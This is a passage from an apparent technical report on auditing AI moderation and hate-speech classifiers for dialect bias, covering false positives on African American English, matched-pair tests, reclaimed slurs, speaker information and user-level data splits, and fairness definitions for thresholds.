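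Slurs explain only part of the gap. The same classifier flagged 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Tweets with this spelling of the n-word account for about 2.1 of those points. Tweets with the b-word, which appears in 1.7% of black-aligned and 0.5% of white-aligned tweets, account for about 1.2. So roughly three-quarters of the gap comes from tweets with neither word. Similarly, when Sap and colleagues excluded the tweets containing each word in turn, almost all the correlations between dialect and labels remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 data, whose correlation with dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they excluded tweets containing either of two forms of the n-word.

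More recent systems still rely heavily on particular words. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four models judged harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The models had probably seen many examples of friendly swearing in training but few of friendly slurs. Chance and Chang's audit of eight AI systems found that WildGuard, a model built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Nearly every system agreed with community members about the n-word less often than would be expected by chance.

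### Estimating dialect from neighborhoods

Researchers rarely know how the author of a tweet speaks, so Sap and colleagues used a model to estimate it, as did Davidson and colleagues. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published this model in 2016. They matched tweets tagged with a location to US Census figures on the ethnic makeup of the surrounding few blocks. The model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a tweet's language comes from each group. Researchers usually count a tweet or an author as using African American English if the share for the Black group is at least 80%.

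The model's scores reflect more than dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) lists some tweets that pass the threshold, including two with no distinctive grammar. "Smh," short for "shaking my head," scores 90% for African American English, and "Roll Tide Roll!!! 2013 BCS National Champions," which celebrates a college football team, scores 97.5% for white-aligned English.

The estimate is also a poor guide to race. Many African Americans don't use the dialect, or use it only sometimes, and some people who use it aren't African American. In tweets from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their race, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the dialect estimate and being African American.

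A more serious problem is that the measurement can be circular. If people in mostly Black neighborhoods use a certain insult more often, the insult raises both the dialect estimate and the toxicity score. Tweets that really are insulting will then look like evidence of dialect bias. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to their results.

The proxy doesn't account for the whole gap, since the 2017 classifier also gave higher scores to tweets by people who said they were African American. On average, it gave their tweets a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by people who said they were white. This ratio of 1.5 is smaller than the 2.1 that Sap and colleagues found when they sorted tweets by estimated dialect. A better approach is to have speakers of the dialect check the texts. Three native speakers validated 2,000 examples for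 *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which draws on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets.

### False positive rates on natural text

One standard test sorts real posts by dialect and compares how many of the harmless ones a judge flags, so an auditor has to know which posts are harmless. Ghimire ran toxic-bert, an older open classifier, on 20,000 tweets and assumed they were all harmless. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. Most tweets in African American English scored low, with a median of about 0.05, so a minority with high scores must have produced much of the difference. Some of those tweets may have been toxic.

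Without correct labels, an auditor sees only the share of posts that the judge flags, which mixes three quantities:

share flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

Suppose a judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for everyone. If 10% of one group's posts are harmful and 5% of another's are, the judge will flag 12.5% of the first group's posts and 8.75% of the second's. It will look biased even though it makes errors at the same rates for both groups.

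Differences in base rates probably don't explain Davidson and colleagues' results, however. The researchers who built the 2018 dataset estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category. Suppose the true figure is 3% for both groups and the classifier catches every abusive tweet. Since it labeled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets abusive, it must have flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. For white-aligned tweets, the same calculation gives about 5%. If the classifier had flagged only 5% of harmless tweets in both groups, about 13% of black-aligned tweets would have to be abusive, more than four times the top of the estimated range.

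Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, found a way to get some of the right answers without asking annotators. They ran plot summaries of films and television shows through five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used age ratings to decide which summaries were harmless. They combined these two new datasets with five existing ones and calculated, for each of nine identity groups,

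speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts.

A ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags texts about the group more often than usual. The overall ratio was above 1 for every group except Christians and straight people. The audit groups texts by whom they are about, regardless of who wrote them, so it doesn't measure dialect bias. But an auditor of dialects could use the same ratio and look for similar outside evidence of which texts are harmless.

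Even with perfect labels, false positive rates can make a judge look fairer than it is. A judge that performs poorly on a dialect may flag almost nothing written in it. Its false positive rate for that dialect is then near zero, but the dialect's speakers are left exposed to abuse. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system performs worst on can look the most fairly treated by this measure. Auditors should therefore also report recall for each dialect.

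### Matched pairs

The other standard test compares a judge's verdicts on the same message in two dialects, so the groups' base rates no longer matter.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used this method on filters that screen requests to image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 prompts in five varieties of English, which gave 23,080 pairs. NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4% in African American English. It also caught more of the harmful prompts in African American English, 88.1% compared with 71.6%. With LatentGuard, another open filter, the switch to African American English raised the false positive rate from 3.8% to 8.1% and the share of harmful prompts caught from 37.3% to 52.4%. Both filters behaved as if they had a lower threshold for flagging African American English.

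OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 26.9% in African American English. Results also varied among the dialects, with NSFW-T's false positive rate at 43.8% for Chicano English but only 8.0% for Jamaican English, about half the rate for standard English. An auditor who tests only one dialect, or only one type of error, could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

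A filter might react to any unusual spelling, so Kim, Choi and Kim also added random typos to the standard prompts, enough to make them about as different from the originals as the dialect versions were, by a measure of text similarity. Dialect changed the flag rates by up to 28 percentage points more than typos did, which suggests that the filters were responding to the dialects themselves.

Matched pairs isolate the effect of dialect only if the rewriting changes nothing else. In one pair that Kim, Choi and Kim print, a boy who is "exhausted" becomes "tired as hell," and in another, an "unmade bed" becomes an "unmade bed all messed up." The first change adds a mild swear word and the second adds emphasis, and African American English requires neither. To check that the rewriting preserved the meaning, Kim, Choi and Kim had another model translate the dialect prompts back into standard English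 and compared the results with the originals. But translating "tired as hell" back as "exhausted" would hide the added swear word, which may have affected the filter. Having native speakers of the dialect write or check the pairs would be safer.

Even well-written pairs cover only messages that exist in both dialects. They don't measure how often people use each kind of phrase, which matters because a few common words can produce many false positives. They are also unsuitable for testing reclaimed slurs, since the two versions may deserve different verdicts.

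### Stated identity and dialect can have different effects

Some auditors state the speaker's identity instead of rewriting the text in dialect, because this is much easier, but the two methods can give different results. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added either a phrase naming the speaker's linguistic background or features of the dialect to texts, then had four models classify the texts as hateful or not. Dialect features changed the verdicts more often than the phrase did, and larger models' verdicts changed less often. However, the number of changed verdicts doesn't show which speakers a judge treats worse, because a verdict can change in either direction.

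Naming a speaker's race and suggesting it through dialect can even have opposite effects. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but made negative judgments when only dialect suggested the speaker's race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Developers may have trained these models to avoid openly racist answers without changing how the models respond to dialect.

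Haq and Saldías measured how often two open models refused to complete sentences on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man and almost never when the instruction was in African American English. But the dialect version also added an opening "Yo" and a request for help to the plain instruction, so its friendlier tone may have made the models more willing to answer. The sentences to be completed stayed in standard English, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a judge would treat a whole post in dialect.

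In a Dalhousie University study, Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in four varieties of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly the models associated a sentence's writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady" when considering that person as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Including both a standard and a nonstandard Nigerian variety helps separate reactions to race from reactions to low prestige. The study concerns housing rather than moderation, but a platform may use a general-purpose model with these associations as an LLM grader.

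### Detectors can also recognize individual authors

Writing style can reveal an individual as well as a group. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) trained hate speech detectors on Reddit and Twitter posts. A detector turns each post into a list of numbers before classifying it, and the paper tested whether a simple statistical model could identify the author from these numbers. With 25 Reddit authors, the model was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for always guessing the most frequent author. With ten Twitter authors, it was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 53.1%.

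The underlying language model, BERT, already contained most of this information before it was trained to detect hate speech. At that stage it gave 40.7% for the Reddit authors and 84.0% for the Twitter authors.

A detector can contain information about authors without using it in its verdicts. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore also compared false positive rates across authors. For the 25 Reddit authors, the average was 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points. They took this spread as a sign that the detector may respond to style, but the test set contained only about six harmless comments per author. If every author had the same false positive rate of 7.7%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about

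√(0.077 × 0.923 / 6.3) ≈ 0.106,

or 10.6 points. The spread is therefore about what one would expect from a detector that treats all 25 authors alike.

In the Twitter data, the author's identity explained 61% of the variation in the detector's scores. But as Sap and colleagues point out, two users had written 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and one user had written 99% of the racist ones. Even a perfect detector's scores would vary greatly by author on such data. The experiment is good evidence that detectors store clues to authorship, which is a privacy risk, but weak evidence that these clues make their scores unfair.

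### Correcting the labels

One possible remedy is to have better-informed people label the posts. One of Davidson and colleagues' five datasets offers a partial test, because feminist and anti-racism activists had labeled it. The classifier trained on it flagged fewer tweets as sexist than the one trained on a similar dataset labeled by researchers, and the gap between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets was 1.1 percentage points instead of 3.5. But it still flagged black-aligned tweets about twice as often as white-aligned ones, perhaps because the activists knew about sexism and racism but may not have known the dialect.

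Giving annotators information about the author can also backfire by reinforcing their prejudices, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of debiasing methods. The survey also describes an automated alternative, in which GPT-3 translates tweets from African American English into white-aligned English so that researchers can correct the labels of the originals. This works only if the translation preserves the meaning, and Haq and Saldías cite research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of African American English. The method also assumes that the right label never depends on who is speaking, which is false for some reclaimed slurs.

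Better labels alone may not prevent dialect bias. If a dataset contains many abusive tweets in African American English and few harmless ones, a classifier can learn to associate the dialect with abuse even when every label is correct.

### Balancing the data

Adding harmless examples in the dialect addresses that problem. Kim, Choi and Kim retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on equal amounts of standard English and each of the five dialects, keeping the total amount of data the same, and the dialect gap disappeared. In another test, they left the dataset unbalanced but drew examples equally from every group during training. Most of the improvement came from this balanced sampling, and a more complicated training method that focused on the worst-served group added little.

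The test may make the remedy look better than it is, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. A filter could learn GPT-5.4's version of African American English and still misjudge real speakers. Kim, Choi and Kim acknowledge that natural examples are scarce. According to research that Haq and Saldías cite, African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it.

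Balancing a dataset also can't correct biased labels. The 2017 dataset already contained many tweets in African American English, and annotators had labeled most of them offensive. Adding more tweets labeled the same way would only have strengthened the association between the dialect and offensiveness.

### Removing dialect signals

A builder can also try to keep the judge from detecting the dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses *adversarial training*, in which a second model predicts the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and training penalizes the classifier when the prediction is right. The classifier should then learn to recognize abuse without relying on features that reveal the dialect.

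Removing such signals completely is difficult. Meisenbacher and colleagues developed AgnoSpeech, which edits posts before they reach a hate speech detector. It removes personal details and then deletes the 40% of words least useful for recognizing hate speech. In one version, the share of Reddit posts whose author could be identified fell from 39.8% to 16.9%, which is still twice the rate from always guessing the most frequent author. The detector's F1 fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. On Twitter, the share fell from 88.2% to 72.9%, and F1 dropped more, from 0.91 to 0.84.

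AgnoSpeech is designed to hide the identities of individual authors. Using it against dialect bias could make the bias worse, because it keeps the words that best predict the hate labels. In the 2018 dataset, the two strongest predictors of "hateful" were forms of the n-word that are common in African American English. The method would probably keep those words and delete the friendly words around them, which a judge needs in order to recognize a harmless use.

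## Testing whether speaker information adds accuracy

A builder can give the judge more information about the author instead of hiding it. Since the 2010s, researchers have added authors' gender, past posts and followers to abuse detectors, and have usually reported better scores. Many of these gains shrink when the detector judges posts by authors who weren't in its training data, so a builder hoping to repeat the gains needs to know how the researchers measured them.

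### Turning an author into numbers

A classifier needs information about the author in the form of numbers. The simplest method is to pick a few facts by hand, such as gender or follower count, and append them to the numbers that represent the text. Training then gives each fact a weight, as it does each word. Waseem and Hovy (2016) tried this in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* on 16,914 tweets that they had labeled racist, sexist or neither. Twitter didn't record gender, so they guessed it from names and pronouns, which worked for about half the users.

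A *user embedding* is a list of numbers that a model learns for each account. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the weights for words. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings*, used about 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news site whose moderators had accepted or rejected each one. Their simplest version learns only one number per author:

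P(reject) = σ(text score + author's number),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A positive number makes rejection more likely for everything the author writes, and a negative number makes it less likely.

Both methods need either facts about the author or labeled comments by the same person. A judge can instead use the author's past posts, which don't need labels. In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) represented each word by 200 numbers, averaged these separately over the tweet being judged and over the author's latest 20 tweets, and trained a classifier on the two averages together. In *Leveraging Intra-User and Inter-User Representation Learning for Automated Hate Speech Detection*, Qian, ElSherief and colleagues (2018) ran up to 400 past tweets per author through a neural network and also used similar tweets by other people.

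The last method describes authors by the company they keep. For *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) drew a network of 1,836 authors from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and linked two authors if either followed the other. A program called node2vec then sampled each author's neighborhood in the network and looked for 200 numbers per author that best predict who is in it. In symbols, it maximizes

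Σ log P(neighbors of v | v),

summed over every author v. Authors with similar circles end up with similar numbers, which the classifier receives together with the text.

The table shows the gains that made these methods look promising. F1 is out of 100, so 0.74 appears as 74. *AUROC* is the chance, in percent, that the judge gives a randomly chosen rejected comment a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one, so random guessing would score 50.

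| Speaker information | Study | Measure | Text only | With speaker information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Waseem and Hovy | F1 | 73.89 | 73.93 |
| User embeddings | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | AUROC | 79.24 | 80.71 |
| Past tweets, plus similar tweets by others | Qian and colleagues | F1 | 70.3 | 77.4 |
| Follower network | Mishra and colleagues | F1 for sexism | 72.09 | 82.47 |

*Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, a survey by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), reports the last gain as 72.09 to 82.75, but these figures come from different text models. The model that reached 82.75 started from 72.24.

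### Where the gains came from

The gender gain was not statistically significant. Men made up 50.2% of the users who posted sexist tweets and 50.9% of those who posted neither kind, so gender couldn't help tell the two groups apart. In *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, Fehn Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018) tested similar user information in three languages. Gender added nothing in English or Portuguese. It raised F1 from 65 to 69 in German, but on a test set of only 103 tweets. Follower and friend counts added one point in English and two in Portuguese. The Portuguese gain is doubtful because, according to the paper's counts of correct verdicts, the classifier caught four fewer hateful tweets and cleared only one more harmless tweet.

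Past tweets seemed to help much more. Of the 7.1 points that Qian and colleagues gained, 5.7 came from the author's own past tweets and the rest from similar tweets by other people. The author's past tweets raised precision from 67.2% to 77.2% but recall by only about one point, so they mainly prevented false alarms. Part of the gain reflects a weak baseline, which scored 70.3 while another text-only network in the same comparison scored 72.0.

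The Greek gain is the smallest apart from gender, but it comes from the most realistic test. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained on comments up to early October 2016 and tested on comments from the next five weeks, so the judge used only information a real moderator could have had. Using one number per author instead of 300 still gave 88% of the improvement, with an AUROC of 80.53. That number mostly tracked how often moderators had rejected the author's earlier comments, so a plain conduct record would probably have done about as well.

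Even a single number can change verdicts considerably. In another version, the researchers grouped users by their past rejection rate and learned one number per group: 1.151 for users with at least 66% of their comments rejected, and −0.471 for users with at most 33%. The difference of 1.622 multiplies the odds of rejection by e^1.622, or about five. If a comment from a user with a good record had a 30% chance of rejection, the same comment from a user with a bad record would have a 68% chance.

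Speaker information can correct real mistakes. Moderators rejected one comment that consisted of the opening words of an abusive slogan, with nothing offensive in them. The text-only judge gave it a 34% chance of rejection, and the judge with user embeddings gave it 72%, because moderators had rejected much of what its author wrote. Another commenter wrote that they knew nothing about "the filth of Greek soccer," which Pavlopoulos and colleagues took to be sincere. The word "filth" had pushed the text-only score to 57%, and the author's good record brought it down to 15%. But if moderators recognized repeat offenders and rejected their comments more readily, the judge would have learned that habit too, and this would have raised its measured accuracy.

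### Recognizing two authors is almost enough

The other three gains in the table all come from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which has a serious flaw. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that one user had written 96% of its racist tweets and another 44% of its sexist ones. (Other papers give somewhat different shares, probably because users keep deleting tweets and each team can download only what is left.)

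Suppose a judge can do nothing except recognize these two people. It calls everything by one of them racist, everything by the other sexist, and everything else harmless. The dataset had 1,851 racist, 2,988 sexist and 10,110 other tweets when Arango and colleagues downloaded it, so the judge would be right about roughly

0.96 × 1,851 + 0.44 × 2,988 + 10,110 ≈ 13,200

of 14,949 tweets, or 88%. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 87, without the judge knowing anything about racism or sexism.

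A judge can learn to recognize the two authors only if their tweets are in both the training data and the test data. Researchers usually divide a dataset at random, tweet by tweet, which puts nearly every prolific author in both. They can instead *split by user*, putting all of an author's tweets in either the training data or the test data. Arango and colleagues retested two well-known text-only classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores above 90. Correcting errors in the original tests lowered the scores to 73.1 and 79.6. Splitting by user lowered them to 43.9 and 34.9, even though this version of the task should have been easier because it merged racism and sexism. The second classifier caught only 3.5% of hateful tweets by unfamiliar authors.

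Neither classifier received separate speaker information. They had apparently learned the prolific authors' favorite topics and phrases, and this raised their test scores. Giving a judge a description of each author makes this even easier, because a description unique to one author identifies that author.

This is a problem for the follower network result, because Mishra and colleagues did not split their data by user. A classifier given only an author's place in the network scored 70.9 for sexism, nearly as much as the 72.1 of the one given the tweet. Mishra and colleagues explain that many users who posted sexist tweets follow each other, which may well be true. But the classifier could also have learned which authors had posted sexist tweets in the training data. It could not have identified every author this way, since authors without any links all got the same numbers. For racism, where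 only five authors remained, the network alone scored 0.6. Testing on authors who were not in the training data could have separated the two explanations for the sexism score.

The 2021 survey describes gains reported for later graph methods. One method added 5 points of F1 on a different hate speech dataset. Another, tested on a French gaming site, scored 89 using only who talks to whom, compared with 81 using only the content. *A Unified Multi-Task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-Based Information* (2024) reports that a system using user features outperformed earlier ones. These results avoid the flaw only if they hold for authors absent from the training data, or for later posts by authors in it.

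More varied training data can help a text-only judge too. Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per label and added hateful tweets from the 2017 dataset, whose dialect bias Sap and colleagues had measured. Although the new dataset was half the size of the old one, training on it raised the first classifier's F1 for hateful tweets on a third dataset from 21.1 to 52.8. The third dataset's creators had declined to release user identifiers, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language rather than users. But checking whether a judge has learned to recognize hateful language or particular users requires an identifier for each author, and an arbitrary number would be enough.

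### Past posts from unfamiliar authors

Chaudhry and Lease used both kinds of split to measure the value of past tweets. The table gives *macro F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Dataset | Split | Text only | With past tweets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's | At random | 80.3 | 87.6 | 7.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy's | By user | 61.1 | 63.6 | 2.5 |
| 2017 tweets | At random | 69.9 | 70.0 | 0.1 |
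| 2017 tweets | By user | 68.8 | 68.6 | −0.2 |
| Arango and colleagues' mixture | At random | 82.0 | 84.6 | 2.6 |
| Arango and colleagues' mixture | By user | 75.7 | 76.1 | 0.4 |

On Waseem and Hovy's data, about two-thirds of the gain from adding users' past tweets disappeared when the judge was tested on users who weren't in its training data. The judge did poorly on these users with or without the past tweets. It caught 80% of sexist tweets when the data was split randomly, but 35% when it was split by user.

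The remaining 2.5 points are uncertain for another reason. Chaudhry and Lease downloaded each author's latest 20 tweets years after Waseem and Hovy had collected theirs. Much of this history may therefore have been posted after the tweet being judged, when a real moderation system couldn't have used it. Qian and colleagues removed the judged tweet from the history, but Chaudhry and Lease don't mention doing so, and an inactive account's latest 20 tweets could have included the judged one.

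Past tweets made almost no difference on the 2017 data. Even for authors with 16 to 20 past tweets, F1 rose only from 70.1 to 70.3. A shortage of past tweets therefore can't be the main reason, although Chaudhry and Lease point out that about 28% of the tweets in this data came from authors with five or fewer past tweets available.

A more likely explanation is how the tweets were labeled. Waseem and Hovy's annotators took the surrounding discussion into account, according to Mishra and colleagues, but the dataset contains only single tweets. One tweet labeled sexist reads, apart from the usernames, "her response is pretty terrifying." A judge that sees only this text has no basis for that label. A judge that is also told the author associates with sexist users can label the tweet correctly, but it would give the same label if the response really had been terrifying. Speaker information is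 substituting here for the missing conversation, which would be better evidence. *Context Matters* (2025) found that features of the conversation greatly improve the detection of abusive replies.

*Splitting by time* is sometimes a better test than splitting by user. A platform judges the same accounts every day, so there is little reason to forbid the judge from remembering them. To measure how much that memory helps, a builder should train on posts before a certain date and test on later ones, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues did. A split by user measures whether the judge has learned a general relation between histories and posts that also holds for users who were not in its training data, and a judge can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

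### Adding biographies to reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs should be the best case for speaker information, since the author's group can change the right answer. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task that tested this. The dataset contains 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English that use terms for LGBTQ+ people, many of them slurs. Five native speakers read each post and decided whether its author was using the term in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided the label. Nineteen teams built systems to predict the labels. One track also gave systems the author's profile biography, but only for Italian and Spanish.

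Scores were lower with the biographies in more than half of the cases that could be compared, although Ferrando and colleagues had expected the biographies to help. There are 24 pairs of scores with and without biographies, counting the organizers' baselines.

| | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of scores | 15 | 9 |
| Higher with biographies | 6 | 3 |
| Lower with biographies | 9 | 6 |
| Largest gain in macro F1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
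| Largest loss in macro F1 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| Best score, text only | 89.8 | 77.8 |
| Best score, with biographies | 90.2 | 73.8 |

The median change was a loss of about 0.6 points. If biographies made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would occur about 31% of the time, so the results don't show that biographies do harm in general. But some systems handled biographies badly, and none gained much from them.

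Even the largest gain, 3.4 points, could be due to chance. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained one standard model five times with different random starting points, and its F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points. They measured this on a smaller set of posts than the official test, so the official scores may vary less. But the official test contained only about 140 reclaimed uses in Italian and 90 in Spanish, so a few posts could change a score noticeably.

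Most teams trained small language models for the task, but one used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. With biographies, the model's F1 score rose by 1.3 points in Italian and fell by 1.1 in Spanish. Stronger models might get more out of a biography, but they would still be limited to the information in it.

### Why the biographies didn't help

Two of the teams with large losses blamed the biographies. Many contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid," which added noise to the model's input. Some biographies are very informative. One Spanish author's biography mentions that people call her a "bollera," a slur for lesbians. But Tedeschini and Fasulo give an example of an author who proudly reclaims a slur and whose biography lists only a profession and a city. A third team had trained its model on text without emojis, so the model couldn't properly read symbols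 that appeared in 34.3% of biographies, compared with 9.9% of posts.

Distraction probably explains some of the largest losses, but not why better systems gained so little, since a good model can learn to ignore "Madrid." The organizers' baseline, which marks the biography and the post as separate inputs, gained 2.5 points in Italian and lost 0.3 in Spanish.

Another possibility is that the wording of the posts already showed whether a slur was reclaimed. In the Italian test data, spellings of "frocio," a slur for gay men, with two letters swapped appeared 61 times, always in reclaimed uses. The word "trans" appeared 456 times, and 451 of these were not reclaimed. A judge that used these two patterns would gain little accuracy from a biography. The organizers may have strengthened such patterns by searching for posts with words like "pride" and "rainbow" near the slur.

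Biographies helped less often in Spanish than in Italian, although the Spanish words reveal less about whether a use is reclaimed. "Marica," for example, appeared in 24 reclaimed and 31 other uses. If shortcuts were the whole explanation, biographies should have helped more in Spanish. But the Spanish labels were also less reliable (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, compared with 0.60 in Italian), which could have hidden a real benefit.

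What the annotators saw may matter most. Ferrando and colleagues write that a biography can help annotators consider whether the speaker may legitimately use a word, but their description of the labeling doesn't state whether annotators saw any biographies. If they saw only the post, their label can't depend on the biography:

P(label | post, biography) = P(label | post).

A perfect text-only judge would then gain nothing from the biography, even if the author's identity matters to whether the slur really was reclaimed. The test would measure how well a judge predicts the labels given by readers who didn't know the author. Dorn and colleagues' annotators did know what kind of author to assume, so in their experiment, stating the author's group could help a model match the labels.

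The outcome was different in SardiStance, an earlier task in the same Italian evaluation series that concerned authors' political stance. Ferrando and colleagues report that systems with contextual information did much better there than systems with text alone. A political stance usually lasts longer than one post, so other information about a person can reveal it, whereas whether a particular use of a slur is friendly depends more on the occasion. *Will I Get Hate Speech?* (2025) also suggests that the value of speaker information varies with the task. It predicts how many abusive replies a post will receive, and features of the user's identity didn't improve the predictions. The content of the post mattered most.

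### Guessing what the author is

When speakers don't state their group, a builder may try to infer it, as Tedeschini and Fasulo did for MultiPRIDE. They had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each post and biography and decide whether they suggested membership of the LGBTQ+ community or solidarity with it. They trained a smaller model to predict these guesses, joined it to a second model trained to recognize reclaimed slurs, and let the combined system learn how much to rely on each.

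The combined system did no better than a standard model that took the post and the biography as input. Its F1 on the development data was 88 in Italian, compared with 90 for the standard model, and 64 in Spanish, compared with 67. Neither difference was statistically significant.

There is a general reason to expect this. The guess about membership is computed from the post and the biography, which the judge already has, so it contains no new information about the author:

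P(reclaimed | post, biography, guess) = P(reclaimed | post, biography).

A guess can help if the language model making it has information the judge lacks, such as what a certain flag emoji means. But it can't replace a fact missing from the text. Tedeschini and Fasulo warn of misclassification, stereotyping and invasion of privacy, and they treat the guesses as training signals rather than facts about anyone.

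Inference from abusive text alone seems to be especially weak. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020), in *Too good to be true?*, asked 789 British adults to write an insulting text of about 120 words about their least favorite politician, then trained models to predict the writers' traits. The best model got the writer's gender right 70% of the time, but always guessing "male" would have been right 64% of the time. The best prediction of age was off by 10.0 years on average. The writers' ages had a standard deviation of 12.7 years, and if ages follow a bell curve, giving everyone the average age would be off by about

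0.80 × 12.7 ≈ 10.2 years.

The model had therefore learned almost nothing about age. Longer samples can reveal more. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a study that used all the tweets on a profile and identified the user's gender correctly 91.8% of the time. But a moderation judge often has to assess a short post from someone with little history.

### A test procedure

A builder should start with the labels. If the rule depends on who is speaking, annotators need to know the speaker's group, or at least assume one. If information about the speaker is only evidence, annotators should judge the harm from the best information available, such as the full thread, but shouldn't see the conduct record that the judge will receive. Otherwise the judge may score well by copying the annotators' suspicion of repeat offenders.

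Next, the builder should split the data by user and, if the judge will remember accounts, also by time. Speaker information must date from before the post it helps to judge. This excludes later posts and any penalties for the post itself. For example, a suspension for a hateful post would reveal that the post was hateful.

The comparison should then include three judges of the same design, each trained several times with different random starting points. One gets only the text, one gets the text with the real speaker information, and one gets the text with *shuffled* speaker information, in which each author is given the description of another author chosen at random. All of an author's posts should get the same shuffled description, so that the judge can still use it to identify the author even though it is false.

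Suppose that on a split by time, the text-only judge scores 70, the judge with shuffled information 73 and the judge with real information 74. Three of the four points gained with real information come from recognizing authors, and only one from what the descriptions contain. On a split by user, the judge has not seen the test authors before, so the shuffled judge should score about 70. If it scores 66, the extra input is distracting the judge, as some MultiPRIDE teams suspected their biographies did. If real information brings the score back to 70, it is informative but not worth adding in that form.

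A useful fourth judge would get one number per account, such as the share of past posts that moderators removed. On Gazzetta, this comparison would have shown that the elaborate embeddings added only 0.18 points of AUROC. To estimate the margin of error, the builder should repeatedly resample whole authors rather than single posts. In a dataset where one person wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, thousands of tweets may provide little more evidence than a sample of a few dozen people.

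Finally, the results for new accounts need a separate row. New accounts write a small share of posts but make up a larger share of people. On Gazzetta, users with ten or fewer comments in the training data wrote 13% of the test comments but were 30% of the commenters. Chaudhry and Lease found little sign that past tweets help when there are only a few of them. For authors with five or fewer past tweets, F1 on the 2017 data was 69.6 without those tweets and 69.4 with them. On Waseem and Hovy's data, it fell from 75.8 to 68.0, although that comparison used only 58 tweets.

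A judge that uses speaker information also needs a default for users with no history. The Gazzetta judge that learned one number per type of user gave newcomers 0.256, slightly more than the 0.198 it gave users who had between a third and two-thirds of their comments rejected. The odds of rejection were about twice as high for a newcomer as for an established user in good standing who wrote the same comment. Some new accounts belong to people the platform has already banned, and a judge that relies on conduct records is least effective against them. But a suspicious default mostly harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong, so the builder should compare their false positive rate under this judge with their rate under the text-only judge.

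## Setting thresholds when groups differ

The operator turns a judge's scores into verdicts by setting a threshold. The Gazzetta judge scored newcomers more harshly than established users in good standing, so a single threshold would probably remove more of the newcomers' harmless comments. The operator could correct the scores, give newcomers their own threshold, or accept the gap if newcomers break the rules more often. Which response is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and three common definitions usually conflict when some groups post harmful content more often than others.

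### Three definitions of equal treatment

*Calibration within groups* means that a score has the same meaning for every group:

P(harmful | score = s, group = g) = s, for every score s and group g.

Without this, a moderator who knew the author's group would have a reason to read the same score differently for different people.

*Equal false positive rates* protect authors who have done nothing wrong:

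P(flagged | harmless, group = g) is the same for every g.

*Equal true positive rates* protect the people whom harmful posts target. The true positive rate is another name for recall:

P(flagged | harmful, group = g) is the same for every g.

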